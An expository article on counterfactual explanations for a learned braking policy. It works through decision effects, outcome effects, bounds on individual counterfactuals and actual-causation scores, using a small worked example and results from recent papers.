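# Counterfactual explanations for a braking policy: estimating what changes when one input is set to zero

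## The braking policy and the claim to be checked

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes how the decision would change if the case were different in some way. For a learned program that controls a car's brakes, an explanation might read, "With the pedestrian score set to zero, the probability of braking falls from 0.93 to 0.27." Engineers get this result by running the program twice, once with the recorded inputs and once with a single input set to zero, and comparing the outputs. How much a reader can conclude from the comparison depends on the engineers' choices, starting with what a pedestrian score of zero represents.

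The program is a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) defines a policy as a mapping from the states a system can be in to the actions it takes. A braking policy is a learned function that turns the current inputs into a probability of braking. An input is a number that the car's sensors or software supply at that moment. A probability of 0.93 means that a car facing the same inputs a hundred times would brake about 93 times. An outcome is something that happens over a whole drive, such as a collision.

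Engineers mostly study these policies in simulation, where a crash does no real harm. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained one in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their policy takes seven inputs, including speed, the type of object ahead and the gap to it, and every 0.2 seconds it selects one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. The full task is a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. A simulation run is one attempt at this task, from a starting position until the car reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of time.

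### A policy small enough to work by hand

A much smaller policy makes the arithmetic visible. It has four inputs: the score s from a pedestrian detector, between 0 and 1; the car's own brake lamp L, which is 1 if the car was braking a moment ago and 0 otherwise; the speed v in metres per second; and the gap d to whatever is ahead, in metres. The rule is

probability of braking = sigmoid(−3 + 4s + 2L + 0.1v − 0.05d)

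where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1: a sum of zero gives exactly 0.5, a large positive sum gives nearly 1 and a large negative one nearly 0. A confident detector, a lit lamp and a high speed all push towards braking, and a long gap pushes against it. The lamp is the odd one out, since it is a trace of the car's own recent behaviour and no part of the road ahead.

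In one logged frame, s = 0.9, L = 1, v = 10 and d = 20. The sum is −3 + 3.6 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 2.6. Since e^(−2.6) is about 0.074, the probability is 1/1.074, or 0.931. Setting s to 0 removes the 3.6 and leaves −1.0, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + 2.718) = 0.269. Setting L to 0 instead removes the 2 and leaves 0.6.

| Inputs | Sum inside the sigmoid | Probability of braking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
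| As logged | 2.6 | 0.931 | |
| s set to 0 | −1.0 | 0.269 | −0.662 |
| L set to 0 | 0.6 | 0.646 | −0.285 |

The factual run is the logged decision, and the zeroed run repeats that decision with one input set to zero. The decision effect of that input is the difference between the two runs at a single moment. Here it is 0.662 for the score and 0.285 for the lamp.

The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the effect of removing one input depends on what the other inputs contribute to the sum. The effects therefore can't be read as shares, with the detector accounting for 66 points of the 93 and the lamp for 29. They add up to 0.947, which is more than the original probability of 0.931, and zeroing both inputs at once still leaves a probability of 0.047.

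### A fixed change or the smallest change

Readers who already know the term "counterfactual explanation" probably know it in another sense. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses it for explanations given to people affected by automated decisions. In its standard example, an applicant learns that the bank refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have granted it on £45,000. To find such an explanation, the engineer chooses the result (a loan) and searches for the smallest change to the inputs that produces it. In the zeroed run, the engineer instead chooses the change and measures how far the result moves.

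The search is a minimisation. Writing x for the original inputs, x′ for the altered ones, f for the model and y′ for the desired output, Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d(x, x′) is here a distance between the two sets of inputs. The squared term penalises missing the target and the distance penalises straying from the original case. They raise the weight λ step by step until the output comes close enough to y′. For the distance they suggest adding up the absolute change in each input, divided by that input's median absolute deviation (how far a typical value lies from the median). An input that varies widely in the data can then move a long way at little cost, and the sum of absolute changes favours answers that alter only a few inputs.

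If the car brakes whenever the probability is at least 0.5, flipping the decision in the logged frame requires lowering the sum from 2.6 to just below zero. With the other inputs unchanged, a pedestrian score below 0.25 or a gap of more than 72 metres would do this. Switching off the lamp would leave a sum of 0.6, so the car would still brake unless the score also fell below 0.75. Which of these changes is nearest depends on how much each input varies in the data. If the median absolute deviation is 0.2 for the score and 20 metres for the gap, the distance is 0.65/0.2 = 3.25 for the score and 52/20 = 2.6 for the gap, so the explanation names the gap. If the gap's median absolute deviation is 15 metres instead, its distance rises to 3.47 and the explanation names the score, even though the policy and the frame are the same.

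If a two-valued input such as the lamp is off in most logged frames, its median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula divides by that value. Wachter and colleagues had a related problem with law-school data, where their search assigned fractional and negative values to a race variable coded 0 or 1. They fixed it by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

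A nearest counterfactual suits someone who wants to act on it. Wachter and colleagues give its aims as understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a different one next time. An engineer can also read it as a safety margin, since the detector's score could fall by 0.65 in this frame before the car stopped braking. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) develops that use for policies with discrete states. Its algorithm starts at the recorded state and queries the policy on neighbouring states, one unit step at a time, until it has mapped the connected region where the action stays the same and found the smallest changes that change the action. In a simple taxi game, a fully trained policy's decision to pick up a passenger held in only 3 states, while a decision to drive south held in 125. Picking up a passenger is right in very few places, so the small region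 is not a defect.

A nearest counterfactual is much weaker as a test of whether an input matters. "The car would not have braked with a score below 0.25" is true, but it omits the lamp, whose removal lowers the probability of braking by 0.285. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn, in the context of discrimination, that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) offers an intermediate approach. It changes only one input and uses the fraction of changes that flip the output to measure how necessary that input's value was. Replacing s with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 flips the braking decision a quarter of the time. Replacing L never flips it, so the lamp scores zero even though removing it lowers the probability from 0.931 to 0.646.

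The fixed change is mainly useful because it immediately shows reliance, meaning how much the output depends on an input, whether or not it should. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues modified Atari game screens by adding pixels that revealed an expert's most likely move. An agent trained on these screens played well. Its reliance on the added pixels became clear only when the experimenters blurred parts of the image and observed the agent's output.

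### What driving adds

A loan model makes one-shot predictions, scoring each application independently of the others. In a drive, each state depends on the car's earlier actions, and Gajcin and Dusparic argue that definitions built for one-shot prediction therefore do not apply. The reason for an action may be an event several seconds earlier or a goal the car has yet to reach.

The counterfactual with a 72-metre gap changes only one input. But if the pedestrian is standing still and the car is doing 10 metres per second, the car was at that distance about five seconds earlier, when it had a different set of choices. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) gives the example of a farmer who asks why the tomato yield is low. "Plant beans" changes one feature but means starting the season again, while "water more yesterday" is a much smaller change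 to what the farmer did. Gajcin proposes measuring distance in actions as well as in features. Chance complicates this measurement because the policy may choose at random and the same action in the same state can lead to different results, so a state one action away is not near if that action seldom leads there.

Setting the score s to 0 in a single logged frame understates how much a failed detector would reduce braking over the next second. In that frame, the probability of braking with s = 0 is 0.269. If the car does not brake, its lamp is off a moment later, and if the score is still zero, the probability falls to about 0.047, though speed and gap have hardly changed. Other road users also respond to the car. For example, a pedestrian who sees that it is not slowing may jump back.

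A changed decision does not always change the outcome. Irfan and colleagues give clear examples, though they altered the training history rather than the inputs. They replayed a policy's training log without the updates that recorded hazards such as collisions and lane departures, then compared the resulting policy with the original. In a taxi game, the altered policy preferred an illegal pickup in one state, but that state was off the route and both policies drove the same way. In a task where a car had to get up a hill, the decision they examined was identical, but the drives diverged later. On the full driving loop, the original policy reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions and the altered one from none. This difference is an outcome effect, a change in the probability of an event over a whole drive, and comparing the policies on any single decision would not have revealed it.

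*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as few and so far confined to simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. This slightly understates the range of settings, since Gajcin tested her methods on simulated highway driving and bike sharing, and D'BEAST ran in CARLA. However, Gajcin's methods performed poorly when there were many possible actions, and the CARLA policy is a lookup table, which is far simpler than the neural networks researchers usually train for driving.

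### Interventions and three kinds of question

Forcing s to zero is an intervention, usually written do(s = 0). An intervention fixes a variable at a value and leaves the mechanisms that respond to that variable unchanged. This differs from looking up the logged frames in which s happened to be near zero. In most of those frames the road was probably clear and the lamp already off, so several factors at once would make braking rare. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates the difference with visits to the doctor. People who see a doctor are more likely to be ill, but sending someone to the doctor does not make them ill.

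Stating exactly what an intervention leaves unchanged requires a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as a set of background variables whose values come from outside the model, a set of variables to explain, a function for each of these that computes its value from the others and the background, and a probability distribution over the background. For the braking policy, one function produces s from the scene and the detector's noise. Another sets L according to whether the car braked a moment ago. A third computes the probability of braking from the formula, and the car brakes if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that probability. The intervention do(s = 0) replaces the function for s with the constant 0 and changes nothing else.

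Such a model supports three kinds of question, which Bareinboim and colleagues match with seeing, doing and imagining:

- Association: among logged frames with a low pedestrian score, how often did the car brake?
- Intervention: how often would it brake if someone forced the score to zero?
- Counterfactual: the car braked in this frame; would it have braked had the score been zero?

The answers can differ a lot. Schulte and Poupart give a toy football model in which an attacker near the goal shoots only if healthy, and a shot goes in only if the attacker is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. Each player is healthy with probability one half. Of the shots a coach observes, half go in. If the coach orders every attacker near the goal to shoot, a quarter of the shots go in, because half of the attackers are injured. An attacker near the goal who held back would have had no chance of scoring by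 shooting, because only injured attackers near the goal hold back.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data of one kind are almost never enough to answer questions of a higher kind without further assumptions. A log of drives, however long, is not enough to determine what happens under do(s = 0). This is not a problem for a single decision of the small policy, because the formula is known and anyone can compute 0.269. Answering the counterfactual question about one particular recorded case requires more than the formula.

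Even a correct answer to the intervention question is easy to overstate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) documents this kind of overstatement in research on language models. If replacing some internal activity changes how often a model refuses a request, the researcher can claim that the replacement changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal. Likewise, the difference between 0.93 and 0.27 shows that the policy's output in this frame depends heavily on the detector score, but not that the pedestrian made the car brake.

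The zeroed run changes only the numbers fed into the algorithm, and the pedestrian is still there. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) separates these numbers from the true features of an object. An engineer who wants the effect on the output therefore needs no theory of how pedestrians, darkness and detectors influence one another, only the fact that the inputs cause the output. However, the result concerns the model alone. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the quantity a model intervention effect, the difference in prediction when one feature moves between its current and its baseline value and the others stay fixed. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will show a substantial effect for ice cream, even though ice cream doesn't cause drownings. The paper proves that the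 average effect identifies direct causes in the world under certain conditions, which in the simplest case include a model that matches the data's conditional probabilities exactly and no unobserved variables. Driving logs are unlikely to meet these conditions.

### Who asks

An engineer who asks for the zeroed run usually wants to know whether the policy relies on the lamp in general. One frame is a start, and repeating the calculation over thousands of frames takes little compute. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, one of the main reasons developers need explanations is to catch, before deployment, a system that has learned a spurious correlation.

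Gajcin observes that a passenger who wonders why the car turned left will be content with the most important cause, while a crash investigator, who has one drive to account for, is likely to need a full explanation. She gives "The crash would not have happened at a lower speed" as an example of an inadequate answer. It is informative about roads, but it doesn't explain whether the car kept its speed up because it misjudged the distance to the next car or because it overestimated that car's speed.

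An auditor, who did not build the policy and has no stake in the explanation, has to decide whether the reported values of 0.93 and 0.27 are correct and whether they support the conclusion drawn from them. For the small policy, the auditor can check the arithmetic with a pocket calculator and the four logged inputs. For a neural network in a simulated city, the auditor depends on what the engineers saved.

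## Choosing the question the number will answer

The sentence "Without the pedestrian score, the car would not have braked" could refer to the decision effect, the outcome effect or the individual counterfactual, which are calculated differently. An engineer can estimate the first two to any desired precision by running the policy enough times. The individual counterfactual concerns one recorded event, and it can stay uncertain even when the engineer knows every probability in the policy exactly.

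### Three formulas behind one sentence

Let r stand for the lamp, speed and gap, which keep their logged values. The decision effect is

P(brake | do(s = 0), r) − P(brake | s = 0.9, r)

which comes to 0.269 − 0.931 = −0.662.

The outcome effect covers a whole drive from a given start:

P(collision | do(s = 0 at every step), start) − P(collision | start)

For the outcome effect, only the start of the drive is the same in both terms, since everything after it depends on what the car does. Suppose a drive has two decisions, the car avoids a collision only if it brakes both times, and speed and gap hardly change in between. With the score intact, the probability of braking twice is 0.931 × 0.931, or 0.867, because the lamp is still lit at the second decision. With the score at zero, it is 0.269 × 0.269, or 0.072. The probability of a collision therefore rises from 0.133 to 0.928, an outcome effect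 of about 0.79. If braking once were enough, a collision would take two failures to brake, and after the first failure the lamp is off. The probability of a collision would then be 0.069 × 0.354, or 0.024, with the score intact and 0.731 × 0.953, or 0.697, with the score at zero, an outcome effect of about 0.67. The decision effect is the same in both cases, so it can't be used in place of either outcome effect.

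The individual counterfactual has a longer condition:

P(the car would not have braked under do(s = 0) | s = 0.9, r, the car braked)

The decision effect concerns every car that faces these inputs, including the 7 in 100 that fail to brake, while the individual counterfactual concerns only a car that did brake. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe interventional quantities as forward-looking and counterfactual ones as retrospective. Their retrospective example is medical malpractice, where a finding of fault requires evidence that proper care would have prevented the injury. A hospital's average survival rate under a different treatment is not enough to show this for one patient.

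### Abduction, action, prediction

The standard way to compute an individual counterfactual has three steps. Abduction infers the chance factors from what happened, action makes the intervention, and prediction reruns the model with those factors. *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes* (Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a robot whose next position is its current position, plus its chosen move, plus a random push. The robot must stay out of the region where its first coordinate is at least 1 and its second is at least 2. In the recorded run, it makes three moves and ends at (1.3, 2.1), inside the region.

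Subtracting the old position and the move from each new position recovers the pushes: (0.1, −0.5), (−0.3, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.35). The action step then substitutes a different policy, which changes the first move to (0, 0.5) and the last to (−0.4, −0.2). With the same pushes, the robot ends at (0.9, 1.4), outside the region. There is only one answer because each recorded step is consistent with only one push.

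Nobody can invert the braking decision in this way, because knowing that the car braked rules out some values of the chance factors but leaves many others possible. Let q be the probability that the car brakes with the score intact but would not brake with the score set to zero. The two known probabilities fix the totals in this table, and q then determines the other entries.

| | Would brake with s = 0 | Would not brake with s = 0 | Total |
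|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes with s = 0.9 | 0.931 − q | q | 0.931 |
| Does not brake with s = 0.9 | q − 0.662 | 0.731 − q | 0.069 |
| Total | 0.269 | 0.731 | 1 |

No cell can be negative, so q is at least 0.662 and at most 0.731. The car in the log braked, so only the top row applies. Dividing both bounds by that row's total, 0.931, gives a probability between 0.711 and 0.785 that the car would not have braked with s = 0.

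The answer's position in this range depends on how chance enters the decision. Suppose both runs use the same random number u between 0 and 1, and the car brakes whenever u is below the probability of braking. A car that braked had u below 0.931, and it would have braked without the score only if u was also below 0.269. The probability that it would not have braked without the score is therefore 0.662/0.931 = 0.711. If the zeroed run draws a fresh number, the recorded braking gives no information about that draw, and the answer is 1 − 0.269 = 0.731. The answer would reach 0.785 if the runs shared u but the program braked on low values when the score was intact and on high values when it was zero. This would be an unusual design, but its logs would look the same as those of the other two programs.

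More runs never narrow the range of possible values for q. Runs with the score intact improve the estimate of 0.931, and zeroed runs improve the estimate of 0.269, so a million of each would make the confidence interval around either total tiny. But no run shows what the same chance event would have produced under the other input.

An engineer who knows that the policy uses a threshold, and that the zeroed run reuses the same random draws, can defend 0.711. If the log also records the draw u, the engineer can tell for certain whether the car would have braked without the score. At u = 0.5 it would not have braked, and at u = 0.2 it would have. This works only for randomness that the engineers generate themselves, because a log from a real road contains no such draw for whether a pedestrian stepped back.

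The range in this frame is narrow because the recorded event was likely. If the car had instead not braked, which happens with probability 0.069, an investigator might want to know how likely it is that the car would also have failed to brake with s = 0. The bottom row gives that probability as (0.731 − q)/0.069, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Crashes are usually unlikely events, so investigators can expect wide ranges when they study them.

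### The probability of necessity

The causal literature calls the quantity worked out above the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the outcome would have occurred with the cause, given that neither occurred. Suppose a detector failure has left s at 0 and the car has not braked. The probability that it would have braked with a score of 0.9 is q/0.731, which lies between 0.905 and 1. This is the more useful of the two probabilities for investigating a failed detector. The joint probability q is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, because it is the probability that the car would brake with the score and would not brake without it.

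Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, derived sharp bounds on these quantities. Sharp means that some causal model consistent with the data attains each end of the range, so no better analysis of the same data could tighten it. The statement in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) includes these limits when there is no unmeasured common cause:

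max(0, P(brake | do(s = 0.9)) − P(brake | do(s = 0))) ≤ q ≤ min(P(brake | do(s = 0.9)), P(no brake | do(s = 0)))

with r the same throughout. For the logged frame this gives 0.662 and 0.731 again. The theorem has further terms that use the frequencies in the log, but they don't tighten the range here.

The bounds narrow to a single value under extra assumptions. The usual one is monotonicity, which means that any car that would brake with a pedestrian score of zero would also brake with a score of 0.9. This makes the lower-left cell of the table zero, sets q to 0.662 and gives a value of 0.711. Assuming instead that the two potential decisions are independent once the other inputs are fixed gives 0.731. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimators under assumptions of each kind and acknowledges that both may fail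 in practice.

A policy whose probability of braking rises with the score can still violate monotonicity, because monotonicity must hold in every single case and the rise only describes totals. The independent-draws program has the same rising probability and violates monotonicity in about 2% of frames like this one (0.069 × 0.269). *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) treats the bounds as the solution of a linear programme and adds whatever the analyst knows about the causal structure as further constraints, which narrows the range without reducing it to a single value.

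### Gumbel-max: choosing one model

Real driving policies often choose among more than two actions, and D'BEAST's chose among nine. Monotonicity has no obvious equivalent for more than two. The natural extension is to lay the options end to end along the interval from 0 to 1 and see where a random number falls, but Oberst and Sontag show that the counterfactual result then depends on the order of the options. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different action would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Outcome 2 occurs. The counterfactual result is outcome 3 if the outcomes lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and outcome 4 if they lie in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The order is arbitrary and no data can reveal it. Outcome 3 is also an odd result, because the different action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

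They propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude such results. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome j only if the intervention multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. If p denotes the original probabilities and p′ the new ones, the condition is p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each option j, it draws a random number uⱼ between 0 and 1 and transforms it into gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It then picks the option with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ, which selects each option with exactly its intended probability, pⱼ. The simplest way to compute a counterfactual is to draw many sets of g values, discard those that would not have produced the recorded choice, and add the remaining ones to the new log probabilities. For each remaining set, the option with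 the largest sum is the counterfactual choice.

With two options, the Gumbel-max model reduces to a single threshold. Only the difference between the two g values matters, and that difference follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid. The car therefore brakes whenever one random number falls below the sum inside the sigmoid, which is 2.6 in the factual run and −1.0 in the zeroed run. The number falls below 2.6 with probability 0.931 and below −1.0 with probability 0.269, so the answer is again (0.931 − 0.269)/0.931 = 0.711. Stability alone gives the same answer. Zeroing the score makes not braking more than ten times as likely and braking less likely, so a car that did not brake with the score intact would not have braked without it. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity whenever there are two options.

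They acknowledge that data alone cannot distinguish the model from other mechanisms with the right probabilities. They justify it by intuition about what a reasonable counterfactual looks like, and by its usefulness.

Their experiment supports the claim of usefulness. They simulated patients with sepsis, each with four vital signs and three available treatments, and recorded 1,000 treatment histories under a good policy. They then hid the glucose level and a diabetes indicator, estimated a model from the remaining data and trained a new policy on it. Two standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, although it was much worse. Averaged over all patients, the Gumbel-max counterfactuals overrated it just as much, but the individual cases were more revealing. For about 10% of the recorded histories, the model implied that a patient who died would most likely have lived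 under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, an error that a doctor would spot by reading the chart alongside the counterfactual.

Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging individual counterfactuals over the recorded cases gives the ordinary interventional result, which is why the average was no better than the standard methods. Under the shared-threshold model, 28.9% of the cars that braked in the logged frame would also have braked without the score, and none of the cars that didn't brake would have. The overall braking rate without the score is then 0.931 × 0.289 = 0.269. At the other end of the range, the figures are 21.5% and 100%, and the overall rate is the same, 0.931 × 0.215 + 0.069 = 0.269. Checking a counterfactual model against average results therefore can't show which model is right for individual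 cases.

### Keeping every compatible model

The alternative to choosing one model is to report what all of them allow. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. Such a process has states, actions and, for each state and action, fixed probabilities of moving to each next state.

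The method represents every possible causal model at once by letting each value of the hidden chance factor stand for a complete lookup table, which gives the next state for every combination of state and action. A causal model is then a set of weights on these tables, and the weights must reproduce the known probabilities. The braking frame has two inputs to compare and two possible decisions, so there are four lookup tables, which are the four cells of the table above. A linear programme finds the weights that make a given counterfactual as likely or as unlikely as possible. However, the number of tables grows very quickly, reaching 10⁴⁰ with only 10 states and 4 actions.

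Lally and colleagues prove that nobody needs to solve the programme. If weights exist that satisfy the constraints for each state and action separately, they can be combined into weights that satisfy all the constraints together, so the extreme values depend only on the recorded transition and the one in question. Let P be the probability of what happened and P′ the ordinary probability of the counterfactual result. Without further assumptions, the limits are

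lower limit = max(0, (P′ − (1 − P))/P), upper limit = min(1, P′/P)

For the logged frame, P is 0.931 and P′, the probability of not braking with s = 0, is 0.731. The formulas give 0.711 and 0.785.

Wide limits compound over many steps, so two added assumptions tighten them. The first is counterfactual stability, applied to the transition that occurred. The second, called counterfactual monotonicity, requires that an outcome that occurred be no less likely in the counterfactual world than it ordinarily is, and that an outcome that could have occurred but did not be no more likely. A small example motivates the second assumption. The recorded move was from state 0 to state 1, although state 2 was also possible. From a different starting state, the process would ordinarily reach state 2 with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model raises this to 0.65, even though state 2 could have occurred in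 the recorded move and did not. Without assumptions, the limits on this probability are 0 and 1. With both assumptions, the probability is exactly 0.6.

In the braking frame, the two assumptions cut the range from 0.711–0.785 to 0.711–0.731. The lower end corresponds to a shared threshold and the upper end to independent draws. The range stays wider than the single value 0.711 because Lally and colleagues impose stability only on the event that occurred, whereas Oberst and Sontag's definition also covers the events that might have occurred instead.

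Putting these limits on every transition at every step of a recorded path gives an interval counterfactual Markov decision process. The paper uses it to find a policy that does as well as possible under the least favourable compatible model, and compares this policy with one based on the Gumbel-max model. The four test environments are two navigation tasks (GridWorld and Frozen Lake), sepsis treatment and aircraft control. GridWorld was run in a mildly random version (p = 0.9) and a very random one (p = 0.4). The table gives the average width of the limits and the average worst-case reward over 100 recorded paths.

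| Environment | Width, no assumptions | Width, both assumptions | Worst case, interval policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld (p = 0.9) | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld (p = 0.4) | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81.4 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85.4 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37.3 | 2.56 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99.0 | −221 |

The interval policy was built to maximise the worst case, so its lead there is expected. The size of that lead measures how much a user could lose by trusting one causal model when another is true. Results for average reward were mixed. Starting from a recorded sepsis path that ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, but neither policy reliably improved on the recorded outcome. The interval widths are more relevant to an auditor. They depend far more on how random the environment is than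 on the two assumptions, and in the very random GridWorld the average width is above 0.5, which makes many individual answers nearly uninformative.

The closed form is also faster, so speed is no reason to prefer a single model. For Frozen Lake, computing the limits took 0.4 seconds, while sampling from the Gumbel-max model took 100. For sepsis, the times were 688 and 2,940 seconds. The method requires known transition probabilities and a finite list of fully observed states. An engineer can write down the probabilities of a small braking policy, but a drive through simulated traffic meets neither requirement unless it is heavily simplified. Li and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) gives bounds for causes and outcomes with more than two values, and Lally and colleagues prove that their limits match these bounds when they drop the two assumptions.

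### Stating the query exactly

A question about a drive also needs a time window and a point at which the intervention begins. Kazemi and colleagues offer a formal language for this, PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic). It extends an established logic for statements such as "the probability of reaching an obstacle within ten steps is below 0.01". The new operator is

I@t.P=?(φ)

which stands for the probability that φ holds if intervention I had begun t steps ago. With t = 0, the intervention begins now and the query is interventional. With t above 0, the recorded steps since then count as evidence about the chance factors and the query is counterfactual. With t = 0 and no intervention, it is an ordinary probability. A further operator, Δ, gives the difference between two interventions.

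Let I mean "feed the policy a score of zero". This fits the language, whose interventions replace one policy with another. Writing F[0,20] for "at some point within 20 steps", an engineer can then distinguish two queries that sound alike in English:

- I@0.P=?(F[0,20] collision) is the probability of a collision in the next 20 steps if the detector fails now.
- I@20.P=?(F[0,20] collision) is the probability that this recorded drive would have included a collision if the detector had failed 20 steps ago.

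Subtracting the same probability computed without the intervention turns the first query into an outcome effect. The second query is an individual counterfactual for a whole stretch of driving.

The window can also extend past the end of the record. Kazemi and colleagues describe a recorded path and its counterfactual version that both avoid obstacles but leave the system in different states, one of which may be much more likely to lead to a collision a few steps later. The two policies look equally safe if the comparison ends with the record. A query with a longer window captures the difference in later risk by using the inferred chance factors up to the end of the record and fresh ones after that.

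Tests of PCFTL on four small grid-world tasks compared networks trained for 10 million steps with networks trained for 200. The requirement was that the barely trained network, had it been in control, would have succeeded with probability at least 0.9. The statistical procedure needed at most 125 simulated paths to decide any query, and the barely trained network failed in every task. Such a large gap would appear under almost any causal model, but the result in a closer case might depend on the Gumbel-max model that PCFTL uses to compute counterfactuals. A braking query would return 0.711 without showing that 0.785 is equally consistent with the data. PCFTL also assumes policies without randomness, so an engineer would have to move the randomness in the braking decision into the environment. PCFTL is still a good language for writing the question, which is safer to answer with the interval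 method.

### When either input would have been enough

All the quantities so far change one input at a time, which fails when either of two inputs is enough to make the car brake. Under the shared threshold with u = 0.2, zeroing the score leaves a braking probability of 0.269 and zeroing the lamp leaves 0.646, so the car still brakes either way. Zeroing both inputs leaves 0.047, and the car does not brake. Neither input was necessary on its own, but together they account for the braking. This happens whenever u lies between 0.047 and 0.269, which is about 24% of the cases in which the car brakes.

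The theory of actual causation deals with cases where one input seems to be the cause even though changing it alone would not change the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and the bank rejects her. Changing only her gender would not get her the loan, because she would then fail the credit check, and changing only her credit would not either, because the bank would still reject her without checking it. But since the bank never saw her credit score, it is natural to blame her gender.

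Joseph Halpern's definition gives this result by holding some other facts at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. Alice did not fail a credit check. If that fact were held fixed and she were a man, she would get the loan. No comparable choice of fixed facts makes her credit matter. The facts held fixed are called a witness set, and an exact method may have to search exponentially many such sets. For models without causal loops, *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that lists every actual cause of an event, with a proof that it misses none and adds no false ones.

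Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with an average. Their method, Probabilistic Causal Impact, repeats a short procedure many times:

1. Draw the chance factors, a set of suspected causes that includes the input of interest, and a witness set.
2. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values.
3. Run it again with the same chance factors and the suspects at alternative values, holding the witnesses fixed in both runs.
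4. Score the pair, for example with 1 if the actual outcome persists in the first run and changes in the second, and 0 otherwise.

An input's responsibility is its average score, scaled by how often the input appears among the suspects. In a test case, a bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, with occasional exceptions. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is 0.045 for Alice's gender and 0.180 for her credit, but gender should score higher. Probabilistic Causal Impact gives 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit. Without the witness, credit again scores higher, at 0.240 compared with 0.210 for gender.

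Averaging also lets the method handle larger models. In the paper's benchmark, which allowed an hour of computing at each model size, exact enumeration ran out of time at about 17 variables and the estimator at between 73 and 145. The estimator reportedly gave the correct attribution at least 85% of the time for models of up to 89 variables, according to one part of the paper, or about 60, according to another.

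However, the result depends on what the analyst chooses to average over. In the logged frame, with the shared threshold, no witnesses and zero as the alternative value, suppose the suspects are the score alone, the lamp alone or both, with equal probability. The score's responsibility is (0.662 + 0.884)/3 = 0.515 and the lamp's is (0.285 + 0.884)/3 = 0.390, so the lamp gets about three quarters as much as the score. If the analyst considers only single inputs, the lamp gets 43% as much, although nothing about the car has changed. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend varying these choices and checking whether the ranking holds, which it does here.

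A positive score also does not prove involvement. In one of the paper's examples, an enemy poisons the water in a traveller's canteen, a second enemy empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. The poisoner still scores 1/8, although the paper says that nothing he did could have killed this traveller. The method also needs a complete causal model that can generate counterfactual outcomes, and its scores depend on what that model assumes about chance, including the choice between 0.711 and 0.785.

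### Matching the audit question to a quantity

The type of answer depends on what the question takes as given. If the question fixes the inputs at one moment, the answer is a decision effect. If it fixes only the starting conditions, the answer is an outcome effect. If it also takes as given what the car went on to do, the answer is an individual counterfactual, and the engineer should report a range unless the log or the program determines how chance entered the run. If the question is how to divide responsibility among several inputs, the engineer should report an actual-causation score and the choices made in computing it.

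| Audit question | Quantity | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the policy rely on the score in this frame? | Decision effect | −0.662 |
| How many more collisions would a dead detector cause? | Outcome effect | Change in the probability of a collision over whole drives |
| The car braked here. Would it have braked without the score? | Individual counterfactual | Probability of 0.711 to 0.785 that it would not have, or a plain yes or no if the log contains the random draw |
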